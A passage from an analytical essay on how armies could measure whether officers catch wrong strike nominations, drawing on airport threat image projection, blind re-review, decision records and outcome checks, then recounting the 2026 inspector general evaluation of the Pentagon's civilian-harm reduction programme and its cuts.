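Organisations can produce some of the evidence Green asks for by seeding errors. Many airports do this with threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who stops the bag gets a message of congratulations and learns that the threat was false, while one who lets it pass learns that she missed it. Supervisors can see each screener's record over several months.

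Airports rarely publish these records because attackers might use them. Most publicly available figures come from covert tests, in which inspectors try to carry fake weapons or bombs through a checkpoint.

| Tests in the United States | Share of items that screeners missed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 13% | Congress's audit office |
| 1987 | 20% | Congress's audit office |
| Mid-2000s, San Francisco | About 20% | USA Today |
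| Mid-2000s, Chicago O'Hare | About 60% | USA Today |
| Mid-2000s, Los Angeles | About 75% | USA Today |
| 2015, several airports | 67 of 70 (96%) | ABC News |

Inspectors made the tests harder and more realistic, so the rise over time does not prove that screeners got worse. Some inspectors also hid items under their clothes, where an X-ray of a bag could not have shown them. San Francisco's screeners worked for a private company and faced constant covert tests, which may have kept them alert, but the airports differed in other ways too.

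Screeners may also learn to recognize fake images rather than threats. Robin Riz à Porta, Yanik Sterchi and Adrian Schwaninger (2022) asked screeners to rate a sample of projected images, and the screeners judged about a third of them to have visible flaws or to show an unrealistic situation. A screener who catches those images might still miss a real bomb.

Test images can also disrupt operations. In April 2006, a screener at Atlanta's airport saw what looked like a bomb, and the software failed to reveal that it was a test image. The authorities evacuated the checkpoints, and the airport stopped flights for about two hours.

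A seeded nomination for the targeting officer could be an old case, with new dates and place names, in which a suspected command post turned out to be a farmhouse. The software would have to remove it from the strike list whatever he decided, and notify him immediately afterwards that it was a test. Otherwise he might approve a doubtful real nomination because he assumed it was another test. The army would also need to add old nominations that turned out to be right, to measure how often he refuses them.

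If one nomination in 100 is a seeded error, the headquarters' ten officers see about ten seeded errors a day, or one each. Suppose an officer catches 12 of his 20 in a month. His measured detection rate is 60 per cent, but with so few tests his true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 81 per cent. If all ten officers together catch 120 of 200, the plausible range narrows to 53–67 per cent. A month of tests is therefore enough to assess the officers as a group but not to rank them individually.

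Seeded errors measure how well officers catch mistakes that instructors know how to imitate, which excludes any kind of error nobody has discovered yet. The tests also make errors more common, which matters most when the software is very accurate. If the software is wrong once in 100 nominations, adding one seeded error per 100 doubles the number of errors officers see, and they may become better at finding errors than they would be without the tests.

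### Repeat reviews, records and outcomes

An army can also take a random sample of real decisions and ask another officer to judge the same evidence without seeing the software's label or the first decision. This blind re-review can catch mistakes that instructors didn't think to test for, and if it happens before a strike, it can prevent a mistaken one. The sample should include refusals, so that it also catches valid targets that were wrongly rejected.

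Blind re-review measures disagreement rather than error. Hani Abujudeh and colleagues (2010) had three experienced radiologists reread abdominal scans without the earlier reports. The radiologists had major disagreements with 26 per cent of their colleagues' readings and 32 per cent of their own. At least one of two conflicting readings must be wrong, but the disagreement does not show which. Two officers can also agree and both be wrong, for example if a farmhouse looks like a command post in every image they have.

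If a re-review of 100 approvals finds no mistakes, the true share of wrong approvals could still be as high as 3 per cent. In a headquarters that approves 1,000 strikes, that would be 30 wrong approvals.

Software can record, at almost no cost, how long an officer spent on each nomination and which images he opened. An officer who approved a building in two seconds without opening anything did not review it. But even an officer who opened every image may have missed the washing on the line, just as several of Manzey's students opened the right readings and then misreported them. Officers who know about the records may also click through images just to make it look as if they reviewed them.

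Combining records with seeded errors can show whether an officer fails to check or checks badly. Suppose he catches 48 per cent of seeded errors. If he opens the decisive image for 60 per cent of them, his checks succeed 80 per cent of the time, so he mainly needs more time or a reason to check more often. If he opens it for 96 per cent, his checks succeed only half the time, so he needs practice at recognising farmhouses.

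The officer can also record his reasons. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, points out that reviewers can satisfy a rule requiring approval without understanding what they approve. He proposes that the record of every important decision include what would have reversed it. The officer might write that he approved the strike because the morning's video showed soldiers entering, and would have refused if it had shown only farm workers. Someone else can then check the video, or give him a similar case with only farm workers and see whether he refuses. These checks can expose an invented reason, but they require a more specific record than "target confirmed."

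Lumbroso contrasts this with felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges saw a risk score for each offender. Among offenders with the same score, judges used their discretion differently by race. The state counted how often judges followed its guidelines but did not require them to record their reasons for these choices. Economists later found the pattern in the combined data, but nobody could tell from the records why a judge had made a particular choice.

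Checking decisions against outcomes seems the most direct test. It works well for a bank that can ask its customer whether a payment was genuine. After a strike, however, the building and much of the evidence may be gone, and enemy forces may control the area. Investigators can sometimes learn who died in the buildings officers approved as targets, but they rarely learn who was in the ones officers refused. They can therefore estimate the share of strikes that were wrong, but not the detection rate or the false veto rate.

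Even the number of deaths is uncertain. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) reports that the Pentagon made its 2025 count without visiting sites or interviewing witnesses. The monitoring group Airwars counted at least 258 deaths, and the Pentagon had not finished assessing 15 incidents. Site visits can greatly change the estimates. After visiting nearly 150 strike sites in northern Iraq, the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal reported in 2017 that one in five of the coalition strikes they identified had killed a civilian, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged.

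Civilian deaths are also an imperfect sign of a bad review. A strike on a real command post can kill a neighbour whom the commander knowingly put at risk, and an officer can approve a strike on a wrongly identified barn that happens to kill nobody. Investigators need to establish what the building was and what evidence the officer had, as well as who died.

### The Pentagon's civilian-harm programme

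An armed force needs people to run these checks, store the results and pass on the lessons. In August 2022, the Pentagon adopted a plan for this with 11 objectives and 133 actions, due by the end of September 2025. The plan included a shared database of civilian-harm incidents and a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. It also included "red teams", independent groups that challenge a plan's assumptions, partly to prevent staff from misidentifying targets.

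The Pentagon's inspector general evaluated the plan in a report published on 13 May 2026 (DoD OIG, 2026). By February 2025, the department had mostly completed six or seven of the plan's objectives (the report's main text and appendix differ) and partly completed the rest. It did not fully complete any by the deadline. Slow hiring and weak guidance had caused delays, and then officials proposed abolishing or shrinking much of the programme.

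The defence secretary had not announced a decision on those proposals by April 2026, but parts of the department acted as if he had. The Army stopped paying for the database and for red-team instructors. The steering committee did not meet again after December 2024, and many staff left or moved to other work. Officials from the Joint Staff and regional commands warned the inspector general that the cuts increased the risk of civilian deaths and failed strikes.

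The committee never had a reliable measure of its progress. Commands reported their own results in a tracking tool that one official called incomplete and inaccurate. Officials refused the inspector general's requests to observe a committee meeting and to use the tool. The Joint Staff replied that it had verified the commands' claims, but the inspector general could not confirm this.

The evaluation recommended that the department plan how to comply with two laws, which require a civilian-casualty policy and the centre. The under secretary for policy said no plan was needed, arguing that the department already complied because it had appointed a responsible official and the centre still had full-time staff. The inspector general replied that the laws also assign specific duties, and listed the recommendation as unresolved. The inspector general also listed as unresolved a recommendation that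 the Joint Staff give commands sample rules for identifying targets and sample training on cognitive bias.

At a House hearing two days after the report's date, Representative Adam Smith accused the Army of breaking the law (Military Times, *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*, 2026). Army Secretary Dan Driscoll attributed some of the disruption to reorganisation and said the Pentagon remained committed to reducing civilian harm. A former head of harm assessments at the centre told The Intercept (2026) that the evaluation was a "whitewash" that understated the damage. The Intercept also noted that the abandoned database could have helped commanders verify reports of strikes on hospitals and schools, which the commander of the Iran war said he had no means to corroborate.

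Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, citing The Intercept, reports that the centre had nine staff at the end of 2025, down from 40 in January, and that they may not investigate the Minab strike. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the Pentagon has developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. If the remaining staff use it to assess the areas around targets, they will also need someone to check its output for mistakes.

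The inspector general's team finished its work in September 2025, five months before the strike on the school in Minab, so its evaluation cannot show whether the cuts contributed to that disaster. The evaluation also did not measure how many wrong targets reviewers catch. Rose and Allam reported in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (August 2026) that the criticism might lead the Pentagon to restore part of the programme.
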